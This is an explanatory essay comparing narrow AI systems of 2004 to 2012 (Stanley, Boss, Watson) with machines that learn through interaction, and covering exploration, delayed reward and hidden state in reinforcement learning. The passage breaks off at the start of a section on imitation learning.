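# Specialised AI programs and machines that learn through interaction: why the second were harder to build, and what that implies for the date of human-level AI

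## The comparison and the terms it needs

By 2011 artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to get machines to do things that require intelligence in people, had two successes that the public knew about. That February, IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in a three-day match, as *Communications of the ACM* reported. Experimental cars were also driving themselves on public roads, with a person behind the wheel in case of trouble. But no machine could learn its way around an unfamiliar house or workshop on its own.

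Many AI researchers admired Watson and the cars but still thought human-level AI was decades away. One of their reasons was that a program for a single task is far easier to build than a machine that learns by acting in a complicated, changing world. In *Watson*, an essay from the week of the match, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) expressed excitement and some pride in his field, but judged that the winner was far from human-level AI and had little general intelligence.

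### Narrow systems and human-level AI

A narrow system is a program that engineers build or train for one task, or a small fixed set of tasks, and must re-engineer or retrain before it can do another. Goertzel (2023) stresses in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that even a slightly different context or specification typically forces people to reprogram or reconfigure the system. If a ninth column were added to the chessboard, a program that beats world champions would need a programmer to adapt it, while a club player could keep playing, though somewhat worse at first. "Narrow" describes the system's range, so a narrow system can still be the best in the world at its task. According to Goertzel, the founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s mostly wanted human-like general intelligence, but until very recently every AI system in practical use was narrow.

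Human-level AI is a machine that does about as well as people across most of what people do. Writers tighten this loose definition in different ways. Alexander Kruel, who interviewed researchers about AI for a community blog between 2011 and 2013, eventually asked about machines roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Gyrodiot (2020) reproduces his questions in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. TIME defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym, as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Neither definition explicitly requires physical tasks such as cooking or changing a tyre, which will matter for the argument below.

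Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI" through the title of a 2005 book, dislikes the term "human-level". Computers already multiply large numbers far better than people, so a machine that matched people at everything would be vastly superhuman at much of it. He prefers "human-capable", meaning at least as intelligent as people in each significant respect. It seems sensible to read "human-level" the same way, as a minimum. That minimum is also lower than the word "general" might suggest. Goertzel argues that no real system, including a person, has unlimited generality, because time and memory are finite and every mind learns some things unacceptably slowly.

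### Learning by acting: an unfamiliar kitchen

A machine that learns through interaction improves by acting, observing what follows, and changing its later actions. This is usually contrasted with learning from a fixed set of examples. To train a face recogniser from examples, engineers collect photographs and label each with the right name, and the program's outputs don't affect which photograph comes next. A machine that learns by acting usually isn't given the right answers, and its actions partly determine what it will see.

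A woman who has borrowed a friend's flat wants to cook dinner in a kitchen she has never used. The kitchen is her environment, the thing she acts on and observes. She looks at the cooker (an observation), turns a knob (an action) and sees the wrong ring heat up (a new observation), which completes one loop of interaction. She wants to end the evening with an edible dinner and a clean kitchen. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, Sultan Majeed's 2021 doctoral thesis, uses nearly this case as an example of an outcome that a person can recognise and therefore reward. A reward is a number that measures how well a learner is doing, here perhaps 1 if she achieves both and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve a learner's behaviour using the rewards its own actions bring.

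Majeed writes the loop down in a very general form. At step $n$ the learner receives an observation $e_n$ and then takes an action $a_n$. Everything up to that choice is the history

$$h_n = e_1 a_1 e_2 a_2 \dots e_n.$$

A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the learner chooses its next action from what it has observed, so $\pi(a_n \mid h_n)$ is the probability that it takes action $a_n$ after history $h_n$. The environment $\mu$ answers in kind: $\mu(e_{n+1} \mid h_n a_n)$ is the probability of each next observation. If $r_n$ is the reward at step $n$, the learner's problem is to find a policy that makes the expected value of

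$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

as large as possible, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later. The whole set-up rests on what researchers call the reward hypothesis, the assumption that some such number exists whose maximisation produces the behaviour one wanted. Majeed thinks this holds in most domains of interest, and notes that an active body of safety research tries to do without it.

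The cook arrives with a policy from her own kitchen, which includes rules like "if the pot boils over, turn down the front left knob". Some of these rules are wrong in the new kitchen. To find out which, she has to explore, which means trying actions whose results she doesn't know in order to learn from them. She opens cupboards that may be empty and puts a tray in the oven at a setting she can't interpret. Exploration has drawbacks, such as a burnt tray, but without it she would spend the month cooking on the one ring she understands.

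She will probably manage after two or three dinners, which makes her sample efficiency high. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A machine that needed ten thousand dinners might end up just as good a cook, but people would not want it in the flat while it was learning.

Suppose the friend's cooker is an induction hob and the woman has only ever used gas. Half the pans do not heat. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a learner acquired its skill and those it meets in use. By the fourth week she has learned which pans work and that the oven runs hot, and when she goes home she can still cook on gas. This is continual learning, lasting improvement from experience during use without the loss of earlier skills. The definition includes keeping earlier skills because a cook who mastered induction but forgot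 gas would have to start again every time she moved.

Majeed names three features of the real world that make the loop harder than it looks in the notation, and the kitchen has all three. The world is non-stationary, meaning that its workings change over time, as when milk goes off or somebody moves the knives. It is not ergodic, which roughly means that a learner cannot return to every situation as often as it likes. A cook who burns a sauce, for example, cannot unburn it. The world is also non-Markovian, meaning that the latest observation does not contain everything relevant to the next choice. A pan of soup looks the same whether or not the cook has salted it, so she has to remember. Majeed concludes that the standard methods of learning from examples cannot model many interesting problems. He also finds textbook reinforcement learning insufficient for most realistic situations, because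 it assumes that the list of states is finite and that the current state is all the learner needs.

### Three distinctions in one comparison

"A program for one task" and "a machine that learns by acting" differ in whether they handle one task or many, whether engineers supply the knowledge or the machine acquires it, and whether learning ends before anyone uses the system or continues during use. A chess program, a self-driving car of 2011 and a child compare as follows.

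| | Range of tasks | Source of knowledge | Timing of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | One | Engineers, who write in the rules and a way of scoring positions | Before use, if at all |
| Self-driving car of 2011 | One, on roads its makers have prepared for | Mostly engineers, with some components trained on recorded examples | Before use; engineers revise the software between drives |
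| Child | Many, including tasks nobody prepared it for | Its own experience and other people, on top of what it is born with | Throughout life |

The comparison usually oversimplifies how children learn. Other people supply a great deal of what a child knows, as engineers do for a program, although a child can also seek out knowledge by asking questions. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who built his career on machines with bodies, credits Alan Turing with the idea that people learn largely from the culture around them, and Brooks treats interaction with other people as a basis of intelligence.

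Majeed argues that a machine with a wide range of abilities need not have a single general mechanism inside. It might be only a scheduler that recognises each task and passes it to the right specialist program. He considers it irrelevant whether the intelligence sits in the scheduler or in the specialists, since the complete system is what behaves intelligently.

The difference in the source of knowledge resembles Majeed's distinction between planning and learning. A planning system starts with a near-perfect model of its world and only has to work out the best course of action. A learning system has to find out what its world is like. Chess suits planning because its rules are a perfect model that fits on a page, and no such model exists for a kitchen. Majeed doesn't treat learning as better everywhere. A machine shouldn't learn what experimental drugs do by trying them on large numbers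 of cancer patients, and a sufficiently accurate model of the body would let a planner rule out many dangerous trials in advance. His own work concerns systems that combine the two approaches, planning with an uncertain model and improving it as they act.

In-context learning, which became important after 2011, is a borderline case in terms of timing. The model adapts to examples or events in its current input without changing its stored parameters, the numbers set during training. This happens during use, but the adaptation is lost once that input is removed, so it is not continual learning by the definition above.

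The chess program and the child sit at opposite ends of all three columns of the table, but progress in one column need not bring progress in the others. A spam filter that adjusts to whatever its owner marks as junk has one task and keeps learning during use. A program could teach itself one board game purely by playing against itself, and then never learn anything again. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph by Boris Kriuk (2026), addresses the opposite combination, wide range with little independence. Kriuk separates coverage, the variety of tasks a system can handle, from its ability to adapt to a new task without a person redesigning or retuning it, and argues that larger models have brought much more of the former. His broader theory is idiosyncratic, but the distinction is useful without it.

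### The argument in four steps

The inference from the state of AI in 2011 to a view about human-level AI runs like this:

1. Narrow successes rest on engineering for the particular task.
2. That engineering does not carry over to other tasks.
3. A human-level machine must learn through interaction.
4. So narrow successes are weak evidence about how near human-level AI is.

Majeed's rationale for the claim about task-specific engineering is that a single domain usually has structure the designer can exploit. Faces have a standard layout, so the designer of a face recogniser can build that layout in and leave the program less to work out. An account of Watson in Scientific American describes something similar on a larger scale, with the machine applying dozens of different question-answering approaches to *Jeopardy!* clues. The designer of a general system can assume very little about what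 it will encounter, and so can't use most of these shortcuts.

A program that depends on the layout of faces is brittle, in Majeed's word, and may be no use on anything else. Some things do carry over, since faster processors and general statistical methods plainly help with every task. The argument requires only that whatever made the difference between failure and success was specific to the task.

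The need for interaction depends largely on what "human-level" means. If it covers most of what people do, including kitchen work, the case for interaction is strong, because no team could write down in advance everything such a machine would meet, and people cope by learning as they go. If it means science, mathematics, engineering and programming, as in Kruel's questions, a machine could arguably get most of the way from written material alone, although research also involves trying things and seeing what happens. "Must learn through interaction" could also mean either that the machine has to learn this way while its makers are building it, or that it has to keep doing so once it is at work. The second requirement is stronger, since a machine could learn through interaction during development and then stop.

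The conclusion depends on an assumption missing from the numbered steps, that building a general system is a different sort of project from building many narrow ones. Goertzel named this the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014. In his formulation, work on systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from work on systems with narrower scope and weaker generalisation. He reports that most researchers in the community around the AGI conferences have worked from some version of the hypothesis, but that AI researchers at large are nowhere near consensus. Someone who rejects it, and expects a scheduler with enough specialist programs to make a general system, can count each narrow success as one more part of that system.

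Even with that assumption, the conclusion is about evidence and does not imply a date for human-level AI. A researcher could accept all four steps and still expect human-level AI soon for other reasons. According to TIME, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that he saw a 50% chance of it by 2028. To conclude that it was "decades away", one must also assume that learning through interaction was itself very hard and that work on it was moving slowly.

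## How the driving and quiz-playing programs of 2004 to 2012 were built

The builders of the best-known programs of the period published detailed accounts of their work, which mostly support the claim that narrow successes rest on engineering for one task. But the accounts also describe more machine learning than the usual contrast between specialised programs and learning machines suggests, and one experiment in which IBM adapted its quiz program to a related task within weeks.

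### Three races for driverless vehicles

In 2003 the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a race for driverless vehicles. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and existing research programmes looked unlikely to achieve this. In March 2004 fifteen vehicles set out on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. The best covered 7.3 miles, according to Thrun's *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*. DARPA held a second race in October 2005, on a 132-mile desert course. Five of the 23 vehicles that started finished, and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

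In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to streets with other moving vehicles, where entrants had to obey California's driving rules. Eighty-nine teams registered, eleven reached the 85 km final and six finished it. Boss, built by Carnegie Mellon University with General Motors and other companies, came first.

Going from 7 miles to 132 in nineteen months was a leap, but "drive across a desert" overstates the task. Two hours before the 2005 start, each team received a file of 2,935 map points that gave the course, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits, so no vehicle had to work out a route. The vehicles didn't have to deal with traffic either, because officials paused any slower vehicle that another was about to pass. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the remaining task as mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed.

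### Stanley, from laser readings to steering

Stanley was a diesel Volkswagen with five laser range finders, a colour camera and satellite positioning on the roof. About 30 program modules ran side by side on three computers in the back. DARPA had told competitors that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the course, so the Stanford team treated the race as a software problem.

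Each laser swept the ground ahead and measured 181 distances per sweep. The software combined these with an estimate of the car's position and tilt to place each reading as a point in space, then sorted the points into a grid of ground cells. The simplest version marked a cell as containing an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold such as 15 cm. This didn't work because an error of less than half a degree in the estimated tilt shifted distant points enough to create imaginary obstacles. The software labelled 12.6% of the drivable ground in a reference set as impassable.

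When the team plotted these errors, they found that false heights appeared mostly between readings from sweeps some time apart, because the error in the estimated tilt drifts. They therefore made the test probabilistic. If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are two measured heights and $h$ is the threshold, the software marks an obstacle when

$$P(|Z_i - Z_j| > h) > \alpha.$$

The height difference here follows a normal distribution whose variance grows in proportion to the time between the two readings, and $\alpha$ is a cut-off such as 0.05. A 20 cm step between two nearly simultaneous readings is probably a rock, but if the readings were taken further apart in time, the step may only be due to the car pitching.

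Machine learning set the values of $h$, $\alpha$ and the noise parameters. A person drove the car over ground free of obstacles, and the software labelled the strip under the car "drivable" and strips at a set distance to either side "obstacle". Many of the side labels were wrong, since desert next to a road is often flat, but the labels took almost no effort to collect. A search program then adjusted one parameter at a time and kept any change that improved the labelling. Together, the new test and the tuning reduced false obstacles on separate test data from 12.6% to 0.002%. The gain from learning was large, but people had already decided what counted as an obstacle, which few numbers to tune, and what examples to tune them on.

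The lasers could detect obstacles out to about 22 m, which was enough for driving at 25 mph, but the team reckoned it needed 35 mph. The camera often reached 70 m. A road's appearance changes with its surface, the light and the dust on the lens, so a fixed description of "road" would not work. Stanley's software instead took the patch of ground just ahead that the lasers had found drivable, used its pixels as examples of drivable colour, and looked for similar colours farther away. It kept a small set of colour distributions, updated them with every image, and dropped the least-used one when it needed room for a new surface. When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass in a qualifying run, it adjusted in less than a second.

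So Stanley was learning while it drove in 2005, and this probably affected the race result. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera it would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes, possibly losing to a Carnegie Mellon vehicle. Still, its learning was much more limited than that of the cook in the unfamiliar kitchen. The lasers supplied the right answers, and the car never acted in order to gain information. It could learn only the colours of surfaces, and it lost old ones as it learned new ones. The engineers also didn't trust what the car learned enough to steer by it. When the camera showed no drivable corridor within 40 m, the car slowed to 25 mph and relied on its lasers.

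Some of the most useful parts involved no learning. The engineers knew that rocks, brush and fence posts on desert roads mostly lie along the edges, so they wrote filters that estimated where the two edges were and made the car favour the middle. The car could then avoid most obstacles without having to detect them. This rule would be a bad one on a two-way street. It is the same kind of shortcut as building the layout of a face into a face recogniser.

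Ten times a second, a planner compared possible paths that differed in how far and how abruptly they moved the car sideways. It discarded any that the car could not physically follow, then chose the one with the lowest penalty from the rest. The engineers had set penalties for hitting obstacles, leaving DARPA's corridor and straying from the centre of the road.

A steering formula then kept the car on the selected path. Let $x(t)$ be the sideways distance of the front wheels from the path, $u(t)$ the car's speed and $\psi(t)$ the direction of the path relative to the car. The basic steering angle was

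$$\delta(t) = \psi(t) + \arctan\frac{k\,x(t)}{u(t)}.$$

The first term points the wheels along the path and the second turns them back towards it, more sharply for larger errors and more gently at higher speeds. For small errors this gives $x(t) \approx x(0)e^{-kt}$. With $k = 1$ per second, a car half a metre off its line would be about 18 cm off one second later. The team could prove this convergence for a simplified model of the car, so the car did not need to learn how to steer. But they used recordings of a human driver to set two numbers in the speed controller, which were how big a jolt to accept and how quickly to speed up again after one.

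Most of the improvement from experience happened between drives. The average distance between failures that forced a person to take over rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event passed without a failure. Stanley thus improved through a loop of acting, observing the result and changing behaviour, but engineers had to carry out part of it. Thrun and colleagues credit both the "pervasive use of machine learning" and the extensive testing. They also acknowledge that the winning car could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

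### Boss and Google's first cars

In traffic, a driving program had to deal with other vehicles as well as fixed obstacles such as rocks, and a driver waiting at a crossroads might or might not pull out. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes how the Boss team divided the work into three layers. One layer picked the streets, another made tactical decisions such as when to change lanes or enter a junction, and a third worked out the exact motion. The perception software gave these layers a map of fixed obstacles, a list of moving vehicles and the car's position relative to a stored model of the roads.

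The engineers wrote the tactical layer by hand, including its constants. At a crossroads with stop signs, for example, whoever arrives first goes first. Boss's software drew a small polygon around each stopping place, reaching 3 m back from the line with 1 m of padding, and recorded when any front bumper entered it. It then sorted the occupied polygons by arrival time to get the order of departure. For near ties, it shifted arrival times by about half a second in favour of vehicles on the right, to encode the rule about yielding to the right.

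Crossing moving traffic from a standstill needed arithmetic as well. For each lane that Boss had to cross, the software computed a required gap,

$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{action}} + T_{\text{delay}} + T_{\text{spacing}},$$

that is, the time needed to get across, the delay in the system and a safety margin. Suppose these were 5, 0.5 and 1 seconds. A car approaching at 30 mph would then have to be more than about 87 m away. Boss could go only after every such gap had stayed open for a full second, in case the sensors had briefly lost sight of a vehicle.

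Other rules applied when these failed. If something blocked the exit from a junction, Boss waited 15 seconds and then considered another route. If it had not moved 10 m towards its goal in 90 seconds, the software declared a failure and tried a recovery manoeuvre, starting with easy, low-risk ones and moving to riskier ones after each further failure. The team chose the 10 m and 90-second thresholds largely by experiment. The team's paper *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009) describes the safe handling of abnormal situations and system glitches as an essential part of Boss's success.

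Boss changed what it did after failing, which is a little like learning by trial, but success reset the recovery level, so Boss would handle the next blocked junction no better. *Motion Planning in Urban Environments* (Ferguson, Howard and Likhachev, 2008) reports that Boss drove itself more than 3,000 km in all. The team learned from this driving and, according to the trade magazine Electronic Design, could replay the sensor data from each run, find troublesome behaviours and fix them without changing the others.

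The rules did not cover every case. The software could not compute an order of precedence for a junction with four yield signs, and Urmson and colleagues say they did not guarantee that it would handle one correctly. They had also built a program to estimate the shape of unfamiliar dirt roads, but they switched it off for the race because DARPA's map points and aerial photographs already gave them enough information.

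Google, which hired Sebastian Thrun, Chris Urmson and other veterans of the DARPA races, relied even more on maps. People first drove each route to map it in detail, so that the car's software could compare its sensor readings with the map. A trained driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. Google announced in October 2010 that its cars had covered 140,000 miles, mostly on Californian public roads, and by August 2012 the figure was over 300,000. The tests showed that careful preparation could work across many miles of real road, but not that a car could cope with an unmapped road or without a person to catch its mistakes.

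### One clue through Watson

*Jeopardy!* presents clues on almost any subject. The first player to press the buzzer gets to answer, and a wrong answer costs money, so a player needs to know how likely its answer is to be right. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes IBM's target, which was to attempt about 70% of the clues, get more than 80% of those right, and take about three seconds on each. In nearly 2,000 past games, winners typically got to answer 40 to 50% of the clues and got 85 to 95% of those right. Over his 74 straight wins, Ken Jennings answered an average of 62% of the clues and got 92% of those right.

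IBM already had a question-answering program that ranked among the top five or so in the question-answering contest of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Four people had worked on it for six years. After four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13% of the clues right. A program from Carnegie Mellon scored below 15%. TREC and *Jeopardy!* both ask for facts that a program can find in text, so these scores show how much a program's skill can depend on the form of the question. IBM deliberately put little effort into adapting either program, so the old programs might have gone further with more work.

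IBM named the replacement architecture DeepQA and built Watson on it. DeepQA combined more than 100 techniques, none of which was decisive on its own. One clue in the builders' account is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

Watson begins with question analysis. Several parsers work out the grammar of the clue, and other programs look for the word that indicates what type of thing the answer is. Here they find only "he", which indicates little except that the answer is male. They also look for relations between the things mentioned, in this case a pardon and a date.

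Watson next runs many searches over a stored library of encyclopaedias, dictionaries, news reports, literary works and other texts, without access to the web, and extracts several hundred candidate answers. If the right answer isn't among them, Watson can't find it at a later stage. The team tuned this stage until the top 250 candidates contained the right answer for about 85% of questions. A quick check then narrows the list to roughly 100 candidates for closer study.

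For each remaining candidate, Watson searches again, adding the candidate to the words of the clue. For "Nixon" it finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974", and more than 50 scoring programs can rate the evidence. One counts the words that the clue and the sentence share, giving rare words more weight. Another measures the longest stretch of text that is similar in both, such as the date. "Ford" does about as well as "Nixon" on both measures, because both names appear in the same sentence. A third program compares the logical structure of the clue and the sentence, which favours "Nixon" because the answer must be the person who received the pardon.

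Other clues need different scorers. One clue described a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594. A scorer that checks dates eliminates Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and leaves Cervantes. For a question about which country shares Chile's longest land border, a plain search engine ranks Bolivia first, because newspapers often reported on its border dispute with Chile. Watson's geographical scorers and more reliable sources put Argentina ahead.

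Watson then merges candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines each answer's scores into one estimate of the chance that it is right. Machine learning on past questions with known answers sets the weight given to each score. The weights differ between kinds of question, since a scorer that helps with facts may be useless for puns.

The last step is deciding whether to buzz, which depends on that confidence and on the state of the game. For strategy, the team built statistical models of players and also used reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was convenient here because the game has exact rules and there were plenty of records of old games, so the program could make its mistakes before the televised games.

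A core team of about 20 spent some three years getting this far, running more than 5,500 experiments that averaged about 2,000 processor-hours each, or some 11 million hours in total. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, puts the whole effort at almost four years. When Watson attempted 70% of the clues, its precision was about 70% by the end of 2008 and about 85% by 2010. One processor needed two hours per question, and spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores cut that to between three and five seconds. Ferrucci and colleagues noted that progress was slowing, because the remaining problems were either very hard or highly specialised.

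### The match and the Toronto answer

IBM recorded the match at its research laboratory in January 2011, a month before the broadcast. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Ferrucci and colleagues had pointed out beforehand that so few games are not a statistically meaningful measure of question answering, and that winnings also depend on bets and on who buzzes first. Their tests on thousands of clues Watson had not seen are better evidence, and they also put it in the range of past winners.

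Watson's best-remembered answer was wrong. The last clue of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. Both human contestants correctly wrote Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto.

IBM explained that Watson had learned from past games to give category headings little weight. That was reasonable, since some headings are puns and an answer need not belong to the class the heading names. But it meant that Watson treated "U.S. Cities" as only weak evidence, which did not exclude a Canadian city. A person who knows the show can see that this heading is meant literally, whereas Watson used only an average over thousands of headings.

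Watson's answer was a bad geographical error, but the program was right to have low confidence in it. Every player must answer the final clue, so Watson could not stay silent as it normally would when its confidence was low. It bet only $947 and printed its answer with a row of question marks.

### What a second task would have required

The builders' papers make it possible to list what people supplied to each program before it could do anything.

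| | Stanley (2005) | Boss (2007) | Watson (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Finish a desert course quickly without leaving the corridor | Reach checkpoints in traffic while obeying the rules of the road | Win money at *Jeopardy!* |
| Representation | Grid of ground cells, road edges, sideways shifts from a given line | Lanes, stop lines, moving vehicles, fixed obstacles | Candidate answers with scores for the evidence |
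| Data | DARPA's map points, recordings of human driving | Road map, aerial photographs, constants from test drives | Stored library of texts, past clues with known answers |
| Measure of success | Miles between human interventions, then race time | Performance in the qualifying tests and the final | Precision at a given share of clues attempted, and speed |
| Limits of operation | No traffic, few types of obstacle | Mapped streets, up to 48 km/h, junctions with a clear order of precedence | No picture or sound clues, none that needed spoken instructions |

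Adapting the cars to even a second driving task took a great deal of rebuilding. Stanley's map could not represent moving objects, and its planner had never had to choose a route. Carnegie Mellon had two strong vehicles in the 2005 desert race, yet Urmson and colleagues write that they developed Boss's system "from the ground up" for city driving. The engineers themselves did carry over a good deal of knowledge, including experience with lasers and planning methods, and habits of testing.

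Watson is evidence that task-specific engineering can transfer. In 2008, when DeepQA was getting more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues right, the team tried it on questions from the TREC contest, and it scored about 35%. They then spent a few weeks adding components from the two older programs and retraining the final ranking on TREC questions. DeepQA's score rose above 60%, while the older programs, which were designed for that contest, scored below 50%. When the team repeated the experiment in 2010, DeepQA scored 51% before adaptation and 67% after.

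The breadth of *Jeopardy!* probably explains much of this. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team had found 2,500 different types of answer, and the 200 most common covered less than half the clues. Making lists by hand for each type would have been hopeless, so the engineers moved towards methods that worked on text in general. This suggests qualifying the claim that engineering doesn't carry over, because it can carry over to neighbouring tasks, though adapting it takes people time, and less of it if the original task was broad.

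IBM had begun adapting DeepQA to medicine and other fields before the match, but these uses also relied on text. IBM and the show's producers had agreed to leave out picture clues, such as a photograph of a B-52 bomber to identify. Watson would have needed an image-recognition system and new training examples to answer them. To make Watson drive a car, the engineers would have had to replace almost everything in its column of the table.

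## Why learning through interaction was known to be harder by 2012

A machine that learns by acting has to do for itself much of what engineers did for Stanley, Boss and Watson, and by 2012 researchers understood fairly precisely why that is hard. Many of their results are worst-case theorems, which describe the hardest problem that fits their assumptions, so learning to act in an ordinary kitchen or street may be much easier than they suggest.

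### Exploration and the two-button lock

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after the correct sequence of 20 presses. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible codes, but someone who has the code needs only one attempt.

Now suppose a learner doesn't have the code, but can see its position in the sequence, and each wrong press sends it back to the start. If the left button fails at position 7, the right button must be correct there, so the learner makes at most one mistake per position. It needs at most 21 attempts, or 11 on average.

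If the learner finds out only whether the full sequence of 20 presses opened the lock, each failure eliminates one code out of about a million. Trying codes without repeating any takes about 524,000 attempts on average. Guessing at random takes about 1,049,000, because the learner sometimes repeats codes that have already failed.

| What the learner can see | How it chooses | Attempts, 20 presses | Attempts, 40 presses |
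|---|---|---|---|
| The code | Enters it | 1 | 1 |
| Its position | Remembers which presses worked | At most 21 | At most 41 |
| Its position | Presses at random | About 1,049,000 on average | About 1.1 trillion on average |
| Only whether the whole code worked | Never repeats a code | About 524,000 on average | About 550 billion on average |
| Only whether the whole code worked | Guesses at random | About 1,049,000 on average | About 1.1 trillion on average |

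A learner that can see its position in the lock but presses at random does no better than one that guesses whole codes. A common way to explore was to take the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random action otherwise. In the lock, no action looks better than any other until the first reward arrives, so until then this strategy also presses at random. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* uses a "keylock" of this kind to show that such a strategy can need on the order of $A^S$ explorations, where $A$ is the number of actions and $S$ the number of states.

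That theorem is about one crude strategy, and better ones exist. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) described one called E3, for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". Earlier guarantees for general problems of this type described what happens eventually, for example if the learner visits every state infinitely often. Kearns and Singh put a limit on the number of actions needed to reach near-optimal performance.

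They assume that the world is a Markov decision process. It has a finite number $N$ of states, the learner can see which one it is in, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. E3 works as follows:

1. In an unfamiliar state, take the action tried least often there, and record where it leads and what it pays.
2. After enough visits, treat the state as known.
3. Build a model of the known states, with a single imaginary state standing for everything else.
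4. Use the model to compute the plan that earns most within the known states over the next $T$ steps, and the plan most likely to leave them.
5. Follow the earning plan if it comes close to the best possible return. Otherwise follow the exploring plan.

In the proof, if the best policy in the whole world has a return that is $\alpha$ higher than that of any policy that stays within the known states, the difference must come from leaving them. Some plan therefore has at least an $\alpha/G$ chance of reaching an unfamiliar state, where $G$ is the largest possible return over $T$ steps. Exploration has to end because there are only $N$ states to learn. With high probability, E3 gets near-best results after a number of steps that is polynomial in $N$, $T$ and the required accuracy, so it avoids the kind of exponential growth seen in the lock.

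A polynomial bound can still be very large. The number of visits that the proof requires before a state is known grows with the fourth power of the number of states, $N$, so doubling $N$ multiplies it by 16. Later algorithms improved on this, and *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) analysed a family of methods with polynomial guarantees. According to Langford, the best of these need a number of explorations roughly proportional to $S \times A$, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors.

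But $S$ is enormous in most places where people work. A kitchen with 30 objects, each in one of ten places, has $10^{30}$ states. A learner that visited a new one every nanosecond would need about 30 trillion years to see them all. Kearns and Singh acknowledge that they don't address very large numbers of states, or states that the learner can't observe. E3 treats every arrangement of the kitchen as a separate state, so a learner that finds the knives while the salt is on the left-hand shelf has to find them again once somebody moves the salt. A cook knows that moving the salt doesn't move the knives, but the theorem doesn't allow for that knowledge.

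E3's guarantee also permits some disastrous exploration. In the version where later rewards count for less, E3 ends with a policy that is nearly the best available from whatever state it has reached. A car could therefore drive into a ravine while exploring and still satisfy the guarantee, as long as its final policy was nearly the best available from there.

### Delayed reward and hidden state

The lock is also hard because its only reward comes at the end. The learner has to work out which of its many actions led to the reward, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Delay also limits how soon any learner can succeed. Kearns and Singh give the example of a world with one action and two states. The learner starts in a state with no reward and has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with a high reward. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the first reward takes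 about 1,000 steps on average, whatever learning method is used.

A designer can shorten the learner's horizon by lowering $\gamma$, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, most of the weight falls on rewards in the next 100 steps or so, and a reward 1,000 steps away has about 0.004% of its full value. Shortening the horizon makes learning faster, but late consequences then have almost no effect on what the learner does.

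The builders of narrow systems mostly removed the delay between an action and its feedback. Stanley's planner used penalties to score a turn without waiting for the end of the race, and Watson could train on past clues with known answers. But people have to devise new intermediate measures like these for each new task.

Hidden state, such as whether the cook has already salted the soup, is a separate difficulty. Researchers call such a problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The learner's observations depend on the state but may not identify it, so the best action can depend on the entire history of actions and observations. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about 1.1 trillion histories after 20 steps.

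Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how hard it is to compute the best policy when the planner already knows all the probabilities. If the states are visible, the best policy can be computed in polynomial time. If the states are partly hidden, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists expect such problems to need more than polynomial time in the worst case, although nobody has proved it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, in the partly hidden case, a machine most likely couldn't carry out the best policy efficiently even after unlimited preparation.

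Even a fairly good policy can be hard to find. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* describes several variants of these processes for which polynomial-time methods probably cannot guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best.

All this is about planning, which *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) describes as "substantially simpler" than learning, because a learner also has to discover the probabilities. For example, a faster computer wouldn't reduce the 524,000 attempts needed for the lock with no visible position, because the learner lacks information.

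Still, a human-level machine wouldn't need the best policy, or even a guarantee of coming close to it in every conceivable world. People don't solve the general problem either. The cook can discover the hidden state just by tasting the soup, whereas the theorems also cover problems where no single action reveals the hidden state.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

A machine could avoid much of this exploration by copying an expert. In imitation learning, engineers record the expert's observations and actions, then train a policy to predict the action from the observation. This resembles ordinary learning from examples, but it has a flaw, which *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analysed.

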